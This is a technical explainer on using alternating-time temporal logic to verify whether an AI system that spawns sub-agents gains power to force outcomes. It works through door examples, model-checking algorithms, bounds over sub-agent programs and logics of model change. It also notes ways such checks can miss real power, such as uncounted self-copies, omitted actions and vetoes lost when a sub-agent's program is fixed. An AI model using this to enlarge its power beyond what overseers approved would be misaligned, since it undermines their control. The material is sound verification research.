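# Using alternating-time temporal logic to check whether delegating to AI sub-agents enlarges what a system can force

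## What does it mean in ATL for an agent to force an outcome?

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for stating what a group of agents can bring about over time, whatever everyone else does. It comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that checks hardware and software designs by mathematical proof. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman presented it in a 1997 conference paper, *Alternating-time Temporal Logic*, and the definitions below come from the longer journal version, *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002). Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues write in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) that ATL and its more expressive relative, ATL\*, are probably the most popular logics for reasoning about strategic ability. They point out that many security requirements are claims of inability, such as the requirement that an unauthorised user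 have no way to compromise the system.

When an AI system hands parts of a task to sub-agents, we can similarly ask whether the system and its sub-agents can together force an outcome that the system could not have forced alone. The answer depends on what "force" means, which ATL defines exactly.

For example, a door has two buttons, left and right, that are too far apart for one agent to press both in the same step. The door opens only if both are pressed in the same step, and then it stays open. In each step, an agent can press left, press right or idle. If there is only one agent, it can never open the door. If there are two, they can force the door open together by pressing different buttons, but neither can force it open alone, because the other may idle.

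### Concurrent game structures

An ATL formula is true or false in a model that Alur and colleagues call a concurrent game structure. The model has a finite set of states, a list of the facts that hold in each state, and a fixed, finite set of agents. In every state, each agent has at least one available action. The agents choose their actions simultaneously, and a transition rule uses the current state and those actions to determine exactly one next state. This process repeats without end, so a run of the system is an infinite sequence of states.

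The door has two states, closed and open. With two agents, the transition rule in the closed state is this:

| Agent 1 ↓ / Agent 2 → | left | right | idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | closed | open | closed |
| right | open | closed | closed |
| idle | closed | closed | closed |

Two of the nine combinations open the door. Once it is open, all nine keep it open. The version with one agent has only three entries for the closed state, and all three keep the door closed.

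The rule is deterministic. If the wiring sometimes failed, a modeller would add the environment as another agent and give it an action that represents the failure. The two agents could then force the door open only if they could open it even when the environment took that action.

What an agent can force also depends on when it chooses. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with a process that sets a variable x and an environment that sets a variable y. In one structure, the environment picks true or false for y in the same step in which the process updates x. In another, it has two additional moves, "copy the new value of x" and "take the opposite", which have the same effect as seeing the process's choice first. Both structures allow exactly the same sequences of states, but the environment can keep x and y equal forever only in the second, so the possible sequences alone don't determine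 what an agent can force.

### Strategies, outcomes and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩

A strategy for an agent is a rule that takes the sequence of states so far and returns one of the actions available to that agent now. This assumes perfect information, meaning that the agent sees the whole state at every step. A coalition is any set of agents, and a joint strategy for a coalition A contains one strategy for each member.

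Fixing a joint strategy F for A usually leaves many runs possible, since the agents outside A can still do as they like. The outcomes of F from a state q, written out(q, F), are all the runs that start in q and in which, at every step, the members of A take the actions that F prescribes while the others take any actions they have. The central definition follows directly:

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true at a state q if and only if the agents in A have a joint strategy F such that every run in out(q, F) satisfies ψ.

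When this holds, A can force ψ. The goal ψ describes a run, and in ATL it has one of these forms:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ next p: p holds in the very next state.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ always p: p holds in every state of the run, the current one included.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ p until q: some state of the run satisfies q, and p holds in every state before it.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ eventually p: some state of the run satisfies p. This is shorthand for "true until p".

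In the closed state of the two-agent door, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ next open is true, because if agent 1 presses left and agent 2 presses right, the only possible next state is open. ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ eventually open is false, because whatever strategy agent 1 follows, agent 2 could idle forever, and then the door never opens. ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ always closed is true, because agent 1 can idle forever, and then nothing agent 2 does will open the door. The same is true of agent 2, so each agent can keep the door closed but needs the other to open it.

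Older temporal logics could express what a coalition can force only in two cases, when it contains every agent and when it contains none. ⟨⟨all agents⟩⟩ψ is true when some run satisfies ψ, because the agents together can steer the system along any run it has. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ is true when every run satisfies ψ, because no agent commits to a strategy. Alur and colleagues give the example of a shared-memory protocol in which no processor should ever be permanently blocked from a memory cell. Earlier verifiers had written this requirement as "there is always some run on which the processor reads the cell and some run on which it writes". That can be true merely because all the processors could cooperate to give this one access. The ATL version requires that the processor have its own strategy for getting access, whatever the rest of the system does.

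Formulas can also be nested. In another of their examples, a train must ask a controller for permission before it enters a crossing. One formula, true throughout the model, says that whenever the train is outside without permission, the controller can keep it outside. Another says that whenever the train is outside, the train and controller together can get it in. The train cannot get in by itself, since the controller may refuse every request, and the controller cannot make it enter. As with the door, the two can force together what neither can force alone, but here only one party moves at a time. Joint power can therefore come from a sequence of steps controlled by different agents, as well as from simultaneous moves such as pressing two buttons.

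### One strategy against every behaviour

Under the definition of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, *there is* a joint strategy for coalition A that achieves the goal *for all* behaviours of the others. The order of these quantifiers matters because the coalition must first commit to one strategy that works whatever the others do.

Reversing the order gives a weaker power. Suppose the two agents at the door can no longer idle, so each must press left or right at every step. Whichever button agent 2 presses, agent 1 could open the door by pressing the other. But no single press works against both of agent 2's options, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ next open is false. Pauly's *Logic for Social Software* (2001) uses the standard names for the two orders. A coalition is α-effective for a result if it has one choice that works against every behaviour of the others, and β-effective if for every behaviour of the others it has some choice that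 works. Forcing in ATL means α-effectivity. At the original door, where agents can idle, agent 1 lacks even β-effectivity, because neither button opens the door if agent 2 idles.

In the door example without idling, agent 1 cannot force the door open in the next step, and agent 2 cannot force it to stay closed, because agent 1 might press the other button. Alur and colleagues use a structure with this same pattern to show that if a coalition cannot force p, it does not follow that the remaining agents can prevent p. The inference is valid only in special cases, such as turn-based structures, where only one agent has a choice in each state. So when ATL is used as a safety check, a proof that a system cannot force a harmful outcome does not show that anyone can prevent that outcome.

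An agent can force an outcome in ATL only if it has a strategy that produces the outcome in every run the strategy allows, however unlikely some of those runs are. In the door example without idling, suppose agent 1 tossed a fresh coin at each step to decide which button to press. Whatever agent 2 did, the two presses would differ with probability one half each time, so the door would eventually open with probability 1. ATL still counts ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ eventually open as false, because its strategies contain no coin tosses, and for any fixed rule that agent 1 follows there is a run in which agent 2 happens to press the same button every time.

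Some logicians think this standard is too severe for the everyday word "can". Broersen, in *CTL.STIT* (2010), observes that by this standard hardly anyone can open an ordinary door, since somebody on the other side might hold it shut. He calls the ability that ATL expresses "of a very idealized kind". He proposes a richer logic with formulas for what an agent is actually doing, which can express what agents 2 and 3 are able to do if agent 1 keeps the communication channel up. ATL has no such formulas, so it can describe which strategies exist but not which one, if any, an agent follows.

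Alur and colleagues offer a milder repair that stays closer to ATL, in which the modeller can rule out certain behaviours of the other agents as unfair. In the train example, suppose the controller may not forever refuse a train that keeps requesting entry. The train can then force its way into the crossing on its own by repeating its request. It has the same moves as before and gains this ability only because the model restricts the controller. What an agent can force in ATL therefore always depends partly on what the model assumes about the other agents.

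The strictness of this definition is mostly useful for studying delegation. If a system with sub-agents can force an outcome in this sense, the outcome does not depend on luck or on anyone else's cooperation. Negative results need more care, because a system that cannot force an outcome may still bring it about nearly always.

### What a coalition can force in one step

Much of the theory involves only a single step. For this case, *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) introduces a separate language, Coalition Logic, in which [C]φ means that coalition C can make φ true in the next state. Coalition Logic is the part of ATL that uses only "next". It is based on the effectivity function, which *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) adopts from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. For a given state, the effectivity function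 E assigns to each coalition C the collection E(C) of all sets X of states such that C can force the next state to lie in X. E(C) contains sets of states because a coalition often cannot choose the next state, only narrow it down.

For the closed door and two agents the whole function fits in a small table:

| Coalition | Sets into which it can force the next state |
|---|---|
| nobody | {closed, open} |
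| agent 1 | {closed}, {closed, open} |
| agent 2 | {closed}, {closed, open} |
| both | {closed}, {open}, {closed, open} |

Two laws hold for every concurrent game structure, and both have short proofs.

*Monotonicity.* If A can force ψ and B contains A, then B can force ψ. The members of A can keep the joint strategy F that forces ψ, whatever strategies the other members of B use. Every run that can result is in out(q, F), because out(q, F) already allows those other members to do anything, and every run in out(q, F) satisfies ψ.

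Forcing is *superadditive*, which means that if A and B, with no members in common, can force the next state into X and Y respectively, then together they can force it into X ∩ Y. Suppose A takes a joint action that guarantees X and B takes one that guarantees Y. A's action works whatever everyone else does, including B, so the next state lies in X. By the same reasoning, it also lies in Y.

The second proof works only if the coalitions are disjoint, because an agent in both might have to take two different actions at once. For example, the coalition {1,2} can force the door open and can force it to stay closed, but not both. The argument applies to whole strategies as well as single steps. If A can keep p true forever and B, disjoint from A, can keep q true forever, then together they can keep both true forever.

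Superadditivity also depends on the agents being independent, meaning that any available action of one coalition can be combined with any available action of a disjoint one. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) lists this as one of three assumptions in standard models of coalition power. The other two are that every coalition always has some joint action available and that the combined actions of all agents have a unique outcome. Independence allows A and B to carry out their halves of the plan at the same time. Suppose the two agents at the door are programs that share one robot arm. Each can press left and each can press right, but agent 1 cannot press left while agent 2 presses right. A concurrent game structure cannot exclude only that combination, so the modeller has to keep it and specify in the transition rule what the arm does when the two commands collide. If the modeller forgets to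 do this, the pair will have a power in the model that it does not have in reality.

Monotonicity compares coalitions within one fixed structure. Pauly mentions an apparent counterexample, a team of football-playing robots that may lose its ability to win when a broken robot joins and always blocks the opponents' goal. If the broken robot was on the pitch from the start, the other robots already had to reckon with it, whether or not it counted as a team member, so monotonicity still holds. If it has only just arrived, the structure itself has changed and monotonicity does not apply. A sub-agent that did not exist before the delegation also changes the structure, so finding out what it adds requires comparing two models.

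Superadditivity gives only a lower bound on joint power. Applied to the individual rows of the table, it shows only that the pair can force {closed} and {closed, open}. The pair can also force {open}, which does not come from combining anything that either agent could guarantee alone. Broersen's slogan for this part of ATL is "two can do more than one".

One also cannot predict the new power from what each agent can guarantee alone. Pauly proves this with two games in which each player has two moves. In the first game, one of the four combinations of moves leads to a state t and the other three lead to s. In the second, all four lead to s. In both games, each player alone can guarantee s and nothing stronger, but together the players can reach t only in the first. Similarly, an inspector who recorded only what each agent could guarantee alone would write the same report for the working door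 and for a dummy door whose buttons are connected to nothing. To find the difference, the inspector would have to test what the pair can do together.

Pauly's main theorem on effectivity functions shows that no further law limits how large the surplus can be. He lists four conditions: no coalition can force the impossible, every coalition can force the trivial outcome that the next state is one of the model's states, all agents together can force whatever some combination of their actions brings about, and superadditivity holds. For a finite set of states, every effectivity function that meets these conditions belongs to some game. A group whose members can guarantee almost nothing separately may therefore control everything together. How much it controls depends on the transition rule and has to be worked out case by case.

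### Working it out

In model checking, an algorithm takes a structure and a formula and returns the states where the formula is true. For "A can eventually force p", the algorithm of Alur and colleagues works backwards from the states where p is true. It relies on one operation, Pre(A, T), which returns all the states from which the agents in A have a joint action that leads into the set T whatever the other agents do.

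1. Let T be the set of states where p holds.
2. Compute Pre(A, T) and add its states to T.
3. If T has grown, repeat step 2. If not, stop. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ eventually p is true exactly at the states in T.

When A = {1,2} and p = open, the set T starts as {open}. In the closed state, the pair has a joint action, left and right, that always leads into T, so the algorithm adds closed. T now contains both states and cannot grow, so the pair can force the door open from either state.

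With A = {1}, T again starts as {open}. The algorithm checks agent 1's three actions in the closed state. If agent 1 chooses "left" or "right", agent 2 can keep the door closed by idling. If agent 1 chooses "idle", the door stays closed whatever agent 2 does. None of the three actions guarantees a move into T, so the algorithm adds no states and stops after one round. The closed state is not in T, so agent 1 cannot force the door open.

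From a state added in round n, the coalition can reach the goal in at most n steps. Suppose a second door of the same kind stands behind the first, with its own two buttons, which the agents can reach only after the first door has opened. If the coalition is the pair of agents and the goal is "both doors open", the first round adds the state in which only the first door is open, and the second round adds the state in which both are closed.

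The proof that the algorithm is correct also gives the coalition A a strategy. Whenever the algorithm adds a state, it has found a joint action of A that leads from there into the states added earlier, whatever the other agents do. If A takes that action whenever it is in that state, every step brings it closer to the goal. This strategy depends only on the current state, so for ATL goals under perfect information, A can force no more with memory than without it. In a state that the algorithm never adds, the other agents can answer each joint action of A with a reply that leads to another state outside T, since otherwise Pre would have included the state. By repeatedly choosing such replies, they can produce a run that never reaches p, whatever strategy A uses.

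The other operators need only small changes. For "always p" the algorithm starts from all the states where p holds and repeatedly throws out those from which A cannot force the next state to stay inside the set. Agent 1's veto over the door comes out at once: the set starts as {closed}, idling keeps the next state inside it, and nothing drops out. For "p until q", Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (2007), write the computation as an equation:

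⟨⟨A⟩⟩ p until q = μZ. (q ∨ (p ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ next Z))

Here μZ is the smallest set Z that satisfies the description in the brackets. It contains every state where q holds, and every state where p holds and A can force the next state into Z.

Alur and colleagues prove that checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to m · ℓ, where m is the number of entries in the transition table and ℓ is the length of the formula. Their proof turns the structure into a two-player, turn-based game. The first player chooses a joint action for the coalition, and the second sees it and then chooses for everyone else. This order of moves matches the order of quantifiers in the definition. The problem is also complete for polynomial time, meaning it is among the hardest problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. For ATL\*, where a goal may combine temporal operators freely, the time needed can grow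 doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

The polynomial bound can still be large, because m counts combinations of actions and so grows exponentially with the number of agents. The two-agent door has nine combinations per state. With ten agents, each free to press left, press right or idle, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 per state, and with twenty there are about 3.5 billion. Laroussinie and colleagues stress that the algorithm is polynomial only in the size of a transition table written out in full. A much shorter rule can often replace the table. For the door, one condition covers any number of agents: the next state is open if at least one agent presses left and at least one presses right. Laroussinie and colleagues also show that when the input is a short rule like this, model checking is complete for Δ₃ᴾ, a class that contains all of NP, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for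 it unless some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are false.

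## How can the claim that delegation adds power be turned into a check?

Comparing two models of the same situation shows whether delegation enlarges what a system can force. In the baseline model, the delegator (the agent that hands out work) cannot start sub-agents. In the second model, it has a spawn action that starts one. Delegation adds the power to force a goal ψ if, from the same starting state, the delegator can force ψ with the help of sub-agents in the second model but cannot force it in the baseline.

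If we use only the second model and compare what the delegator can force before and after it spawns, we can never find a gain for a goal like "eventually open". A strategy covers the whole future, so if the delegator can force the door open once a sub-agent is running, it can already force it open from the start with a strategy that spawns first. The comparison can show a difference for goals about the very next state, but only because spawning takes up a step.

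The baseline avoids this problem. If the two models are identical until the delegator spawns a sub-agent, the delegator can ignore the new action and follow its old strategy, so it can still force every outcome it could force before.

### A door with a dormant presser

A concurrent game structure has a fixed set of agents, so a modeller cannot add one during a run. But the modeller can include the sub-agent from the start and keep it dormant, with idling as its only action, until the delegator spawns it. Alur and colleagues' definition allows this because the number of actions an agent has may differ from state to state, as long as it is at least one. One of their examples contains such an agent. Process a can switch a variable x from false to true. Process b can do the same with y, but only once x is true, so b has a single move while x is false. If x and y both start false, neither process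 alone can force y to become true, since a might never change x and b might never change y, but together they can do it in two steps.

The door from the previous section works the same way. In the baseline there is one agent, the delegator d, and the door never opens. The spawning model adds a sub-agent s and has three states:

| State | Actions of d | Actions of s | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
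| closed, s dormant | left, right, idle, spawn | idle | "closed, s active" if d spawns, otherwise no change |
| closed, s active | left, right, idle | left, right, idle | "open" if one presses left and the other right, otherwise no change |
| open | idle | idle | no change |

At the start the door is closed and s is dormant. Whether d can force the door to open eventually depends on how the modeller treats s once it is active.

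Suppose the modeller counts s as a member of the coalition. The formula to check is then ⟨⟨d,s⟩⟩ eventually open, and the backward algorithm begins with the set {open}. The first round adds the state in which s is active, because d and s can press different buttons there. The second round adds the starting state, because d can spawn s there. The formula is therefore true in the starting state, and the coalition can reach open in two steps.

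If the modeller instead treats s as a free outside agent, the formula is ⟨⟨d⟩⟩ eventually open. It is false because, as at the original door, s may idle.

The modeller can also build s into the transition rule as a fixed program written by the delegator, leaving choices only to d. If the program presses the right button at every step, d can spawn it and then press left, so ⟨⟨d⟩⟩ eventually open is true. If the program idles forever, the formula is false. If the program alternates between left and right, the formula is true, but the modeller must split the active state in two, one for each button that can come next.

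An analyst who has read the sub-agent's program and trusts it to run as written should use the fixed-program encoding. Often there is no such program to read, especially when the sub-agent is a trained system. In that case the other two encodings are still useful, because they give limits that hold for every program the sub-agent might run.

### Limits that hold for every program

Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga define the operation that turns an agent into a fixed program in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*. Given a model M and a coalition's strategy F, the updated model M†F is the same as M except that in every state each member of the coalition can take only the action that F prescribes. If F depends on the past as well as the current state, the modeller must first unfold M into a tree, so that each state has a single history.

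Let S be the set of sub-agents, F any joint strategy for them, and ψ a goal that does not itself contain ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩. Then, from any state q:

- If ⟨⟨d⟩⟩ψ is true in M, it is also true in M†F.
- If ⟨⟨d⟩⟩ψ is true in M†F, then ⟨⟨{d} ∪ S⟩⟩ψ is true in M.

Whatever program its sub-agents run, the delegator can therefore force at least what it can force alone and at most what it and the sub-agents can force together.

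Let f be any strategy for d. In M, the possible runs under f are those in out(q, f), where the sub-agents may do anything. In M†F, the possible runs are the subset of these in which the sub-agents also follow F. So if every run in out(q, f) satisfies ψ, every run in the subset does too, which proves the first claim. For the second claim, suppose f forces ψ in M†F. The runs that f allows there are exactly the runs that the joint strategy (f, F) allows in M, so d and S can force ψ together in M.

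The upper bound is exact if the delegator d may write any program for its sub-agents S, because d can then force whatever the coalition can force. If d and S have a joint strategy that forces ψ, the sub-agents' part of that strategy is itself a program, and with that program in place d can force ψ alone.

The lower bound may be too low. In the version of the door without idling, d cannot force the door open when the modeller treats s as a free agent. But any fixed program for s determines the next press from the history so far, so for each program d has a strategy that opens the door by always pressing the other button. This is again the gap between α-effectivity and β-effectivity.

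The first claim is closely related to a property that Alur and colleagues list as an advantage of ATL for systems built from parts. If a component can by itself force φ to hold eventually, it can still do so in any composite system that contains it. The older requirement that some run reaches φ may not hold in the composite system, because that run may depend on moves that the other components never make.

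Both bounds also hold for a program that leaves some choices open, for instance by tossing a coin. The lower bound holds because the possible runs are still a subset of out(q, f). For the upper bound, we can replace each coin toss with any one of its results. If d could force ψ however the coins landed, it can also force ψ with the resulting program.

An analyst can now run three checks from the starting state: d in the baseline, d alone in the spawning model, and d together with S in the spawning model. If the models are identical until d spawns, only four combinations are possible:

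| d in the baseline | d alone, with spawning | d and S, with spawning | Conclusion for the goal ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | No program for the sub-agents lets d force ψ |
| no | no | yes | At least one program lets d force ψ |
| no | yes | yes | Spawning lets d force ψ whatever the sub-agents do |
| yes | yes | yes | d could force ψ already |

The door example belongs in the second row. For an example of the third, suppose a rival program needs the last free processor on a machine. Then d can keep the rival from starting by spawning a sub-agent that occupies that processor, even if the sub-agent does nothing useful. The first row matters most for safety, because a single negative result covers every program the sub-agents could run, including those nobody has thought of.

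By monotonicity, the upper bound should count every sub-agent, but an analyst may also want to know how few of them are enough. In ordinary ATL, the user has to name each coalition before the check starts. Catta, Ferrando and Malvone's *Coalition Alternating-time Temporal Logic* adds operators for claims such as "some coalition of at most n agents can force ψ" and "some coalition that includes these agents and excludes those can force ψ". Every such formula has an equivalent in ATL, but the ATL version can be exponentially longer. The paper also extends MCMAS, a widely used model checker, to generate the coalitions that fit a user's constraints and return those that make the formula true.

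### What the limits assume

The upper bound can fail if the model leaves out agents or actions. Suppose the door has three buttons and opens only if three agents each press one in the same step. With one dormant sub-agent in the model, d and s cannot force the door open, so the first row of the table applies, with its reassuring conclusion. But a real delegator that can spawn two sub-agents can still open the door. The check can also give the wrong result if the modeller omits an action, such as wedging a button down with a chair. Deciding how many dormant agents to include is a separate problem when a system can copy itself without limit.

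The definitions also assume perfect information. Agents that see less than the whole state have fewer usable strategies than they have in the model. A negative result therefore still holds, but a positive result may be wrong, including one for d alone.

Finally, the proof works only for goals without nested strategic operators. In the spawning model, s can keep the door closed whatever d does, by idling. So d can force the nested goal "in the next state, s is able to keep the door closed". If s is fixed to the program that always presses right, s can no longer idle and d can open the door. This means d can no longer force the nested goal, so the lower bound fails. The upper bound fails for the opposite goal, "in the next state, s is unable to keep the door closed". While s is free, d and s cannot force this goal even together, but d can force it alone once s is fixed to the program. A sub-agent's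 veto may be a safeguard while the sub-agent can choose its actions, but fixing its program can remove the veto.

This is because ATL lets agents drop their strategies at each nested operator. Ågotnes and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can wait or take a shared resource, which it loses for good one step later. In ATL, the agent can ensure that it is always able to take the resource in the next step, because it can wait forever and the nested operator lets it switch strategies at any point. If it had to stick to its waiting strategy, it could never take the resource, and the claim would be false.

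### Comparing all goals at once

So far each check has concerned one goal. *Alternating refinement relations* (1998) introduces a way to compare whole models, alternating simulation, which an algorithm can compute in polynomial time and which also has a characterisation in ATL. For delegation, it can test whether d in the baseline can imitate everything that d and its sub-agents do in the spawning model:

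1. Pair each state of the spawning model with every baseline state in which the same facts about the door hold.
2. Remove a pair if the coalition has a joint action that d cannot match. To match it, d needs a baseline action such that every state it may lead to forms a remaining pair with some state that the coalition's action may lead to.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more pairs drop out.

If the two starting states are still paired at the end, d could already force every goal without nested operators that the coalition can force, so delegation adds no power.

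For the door, the procedure starts with three pairs. Each of the spawning model's two closed states is paired with the baseline's closed state, and the two open states are paired with each other. When s is active, the coalition can reach the open state by pressing left and right. In the baseline, every action of d leads back to the closed state, so the procedure removes the pair containing the active state. It then removes the pair of starting states, because spawning leads to the active state, which is no longer paired with any baseline state. Delegation therefore adds power, and the first removal shows that this power comes from the second press, which d cannot replace alone.

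### Logics that change the model

Two models built by hand may differ in more than the spawn action. It would be safer to describe the change itself and check its effect, but standard strategy logics cannot do this. *The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics* (Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2026) argues that this limitation excludes many applications, such as verifying that a program still runs correctly after an upgrade.

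The Logic for ATL Model Building (LAMB), which Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Changing the Rules of the Game*, extends ATL with explicit changes to a model. A formula [update]φ is true if φ is true after the update. The logic has three kinds of update:

- Set a proposition to true or false at a named state.
- Redirect one transition, so that a particular combination of actions in a named state leads somewhere else.
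- Add a new state.

Galimullin and colleagues prove that model checking for LAMB is P-complete, as it is for ATL. Updates in LAMB cannot add an agent because the definitions fix the set of agents, and the researchers acknowledge that the logic does not cover changes in the number of agents.

LAMB can still imitate the activation of a dormant agent. Take the two-agent door and disconnect the buttons, so that all nine combinations of actions in the closed state lead back to closed. The sub-agent s now has three actions, but none of them has any effect, so it might as well be dormant. Two redirections activate it, and in the closed state this formula is true:

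¬⟨⟨d,s⟩⟩ eventually open ∧ [closed: (left, right) → open] [closed: (right, left) → open] ⟨⟨d,s⟩⟩ eventually open

The part before the updates describes the baseline, and the part after describes the working door. If the baseline had no open state, the modeller could add one and then make the proposition "open" true there.

This method becomes laborious with more agents, because each redirection changes only one combination of actions. Suppose nine pressers are active and the modeller wants to activate a tenth. If the tenth presses left, this makes a difference only when at least one of the nine presses right and none presses left, which gives 2⁹ − 1 = 511 combinations. There are another 511 in which the tenth presses right, so activating the tenth agent takes 1,022 redirections.

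A more recent logic needs only one update for this. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) points out that LAMB cannot change which actions an agent has, and introduces ATL with Dynamic Actions (ATL-D), whose updates grant actions to agents or revoke them. In the paper's opening example, a household robot must fetch medicine from a stuck drawer, and a second robot lacks the action of opening drawers. Once the second robot is granted that action, the two can open the drawer together. The model contains the transitions for all combinations of actions from the start. Transitions that use an action an agent lacks are disabled until a grant enables them. To activate s at the door, the modeller grants it "left" and "right" in the closed state. Model checking for ATL-D is also complete for polynomial time.

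Another of their examples shows that the result of the check can depend on the goal chosen. Two robots carry an oxygen tank around a circle of three areas, and the tank moves only if both go in the same direction. One robot can go left or right, the other only left. They can bring the tank from the salon to a patient's room by going left twice, across a balcony. If the second robot gains the action "right", they can get there in one step. The new action adds the power to force "next, the tank is in the room", but a check of "eventually, the tank is in the room" would show no gain, because the robots could already force that.

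*I Would If I Could* also treats the reverse problem of finding a sequence of grants and revocations, no longer than a given bound, that makes a chosen goal true. If the goal is that some coalition can force a harmful outcome, a solution shows how small a change in the agents' available actions would be enough. This problem is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it unless P = NP. The search covers only actions the modeller specified in advance.

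In both LAMB and ATL-D, the modeller changes the model from outside. The change takes no time, and no agent chooses it. Suppose an operator has to approve every new sub-agent and may refuse. After the modeller's update, d and s can force the door open, but d cannot force the operator to approve, so in the actual situation d and s need the operator's cooperation to open the door. To capture this, the modeller can model the spawn action and the operator's approval as moves, as in the version with the dormant presser.

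Another approach lets agents alter the model as part of their strategies. *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) studies such logics for weighted graphs, in which one agent (the angel) adds edges and another (the demon) removes them, each within a cost limit. Spawning a sub-agent resembles a move by the angel because it adds transitions. *Dynamic reactive modules* (Fisher, Henzinger and colleagues, 2011) addresses process creation directly in a modelling language, because the usual state-transition formalisms handle it poorly.

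## Does dividing or handing over an agent's own powers add anything?

In the door example, the sub-agent added a press that the delegator could not have made itself. But many delegators hand out only powers they already have. Suppose an AI system has one account on a server that accepts one command at a time. It could let one sub-agent write the commands and another decide when to send them. The system could still have sent every one of those commands by itself, so the sub-agents together can force exactly what the system could force before. The split changes only what each member of the group can force.

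### Splitting one agent into several

*Refining and Delegating Strategic Ability in ATL* (Guelev, 2014) adds an operator to ATL for this kind of delegation. The formula ⟨i ⊑ Γ⟩φ means that agent i can distribute its powers over a set Γ of new sub-agents so that φ holds. The sub-agents replace i, so φ can mention them and the other original agents, but not i. The sub-agents may pursue their own goals.

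In Guelev's opening example, a vendor splits into a salesperson and a delivery team. The split must let the salesperson and the customer reach a purchase agreement together. It must also leave the salesperson unable to rule out a future in which, after any agreement, the delivery team and the customer can complete the delivery in the next step.

A split consists of a set of actions for each sub-agent and a mapping h, which turns every joint action of the sub-agents into one action of i. It must satisfy these requirements:

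- The states, the facts that hold in them and the actions of all other agents stay the same.
- The next state is always the one that i's action h(a) would have produced, where a is the sub-agents' joint action.
- Every action of i comes from at least one joint action of the sub-agents. In mathematical terms, h is surjective.

Take the single presser at the door, who can press left, press right or idle. We can split it into a sub-agent P, which decides whether to press, and a sub-agent B, which picks the button. The mapping h is then:

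| P ↓ / B → | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| press | left | right |
| don't press | idle | idle |

All three of the presser's actions occur in the table, so this is a valid split.

Guelev's central identity compares what i could force with what the sub-agents can force together. For any coalition Δ of other agents, and any φ that mentions neither i nor its sub-agents:

⟨⟨Δ ∪ {i}⟩⟩φ ⇔ [i ⊑ Γ]⟨⟨Δ ∪ Γ⟩⟩φ

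Here [i ⊑ Γ] means "however i distributes its powers over Γ". The proof has two halves.

*The sub-agents can force any goal that i can.* Suppose i has a strategy f that forces the goal. Since h is surjective, we can choose for each action a of i a joint action g(a) of the sub-agents such that h(g(a)) = a. After every history, the sub-agents work out the action a that f prescribes and play g(a). The transition rule then receives the action i would have played, so the possible runs are the same.

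*The sub-agents gain no power that i lacked.* Suppose they have a joint strategy F that forces the goal. After every history, F prescribes a joint action, which h maps to an action of i. If i takes that action each time, the possible runs are again the same, so i could have forced the goal alone.

In both halves, the members of Δ keep their own strategies. Only the first half needs h to be surjective. If h missed some of i's actions, the group might be weaker than i but could not be stronger. The first half also needs every sub-agent to see the whole state, as ATL normally assumes.

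With only one presser, the actions left, right and idle all leave the door closed. Every joint action of its sub-agents amounts to one of those three, so the door stays closed however many sub-agents the presser splits into. An analyst who can write down a mapping like h for a real system therefore knows, without running a model checker, that the group has gained no power.

### What a split changes inside the group

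In the two-agent door example, suppose P and B replace agent 1. P keeps agent 1's veto because it can refuse to press, but B has no veto because, whichever button it picks, P may press that button while agent 2 presses the other, which opens the door. Agent 2 now needs both P and B to force the door open, since B could always pick the same button as agent 2 and P could refuse to press.

Under a different split, no sub-agent has the veto. Each sub-agent picks 0, 1 or 2, and the remainder when the sum is divided by three determines the action: 0 means idle, 1 means left and 2 means right. Whatever the others pick, for each of the three actions, the remaining sub-agent has a pick that produces it. So a group missing even one sub-agent can't guarantee anything about what the presser does, while all of them together control it completely.

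Guelev gives a general formula for such cases. If i can force φ, and φ is not going to happen anyway, then i can split itself so that only the full set of sub-agents can force φ. It can also split itself so that a group of sub-agents can force φ exactly when it contains more than half of them:

¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ ∧ ⟨⟨i⟩⟩φ ⇒ ⟨i ⊑ Γ⟩(⟨⟨Δ⟩⟩φ for every majority Δ of Γ, and ¬⟨⟨Δ⟩⟩φ for every other Δ ⊆ Γ)

Adding up numbers works for the split that requires every sub-agent. For majority rule, each sub-agent can name one of i's actions and also pick a number. If more than half name the same action, i takes it, and otherwise the sum of the numbers decides. A fixed default action would not work for ties, because with four sub-agents, two could force the default by naming it, and that might be enough to force φ.

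A developer could use such a split as a safeguard, like a safe that needs two keys. But whether it makes a system safer depends on φ. Majority rule prevents a single sub-agent from forcing φ when φ is "the harmful command goes out", but also when φ is "the harmful command never goes out".

### Passing a power to someone else

Once an ability belongs to a separate sub-agent, that sub-agent can join a different coalition. Guelev treats delegation in this way, with the example of an agent i that can unlock something and an agent j that cannot:

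⟨⟨i⟩⟩ next unlock ∧ ¬⟨⟨j⟩⟩ next unlock ∧ ⟨i ⊑ i′, key⟩(¬⟨⟨i′⟩⟩ next unlock ∧ ⟨⟨j, key⟩⟩ next unlock)

Here i′ is i without the key, and the coalition {j, key} represents j holding the key. After the handover, j can unlock and i′ cannot. By the identity, i′, j and the key together can force only what i and j could already force together, so the handover only moves power from i to j.

Guelev suggests that the operator can help express whether an ability is alienable, meaning that its owner can pass it on, but this formula is too easy to satisfy for that purpose. One split gives the key all of i's actions and leaves i′ with a single action that has no effect. This split always exists, and it makes the last part of the formula true whenever i can unlock and j cannot. The formula would therefore also be true of a lock that opens only to i's fingerprint. A formula ⟨i ⊑ Γ⟩φ is true whenever a suitable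 mapping exists, even if nobody could build a device that implements it, so the modeller has to judge separately which splits are realistic.

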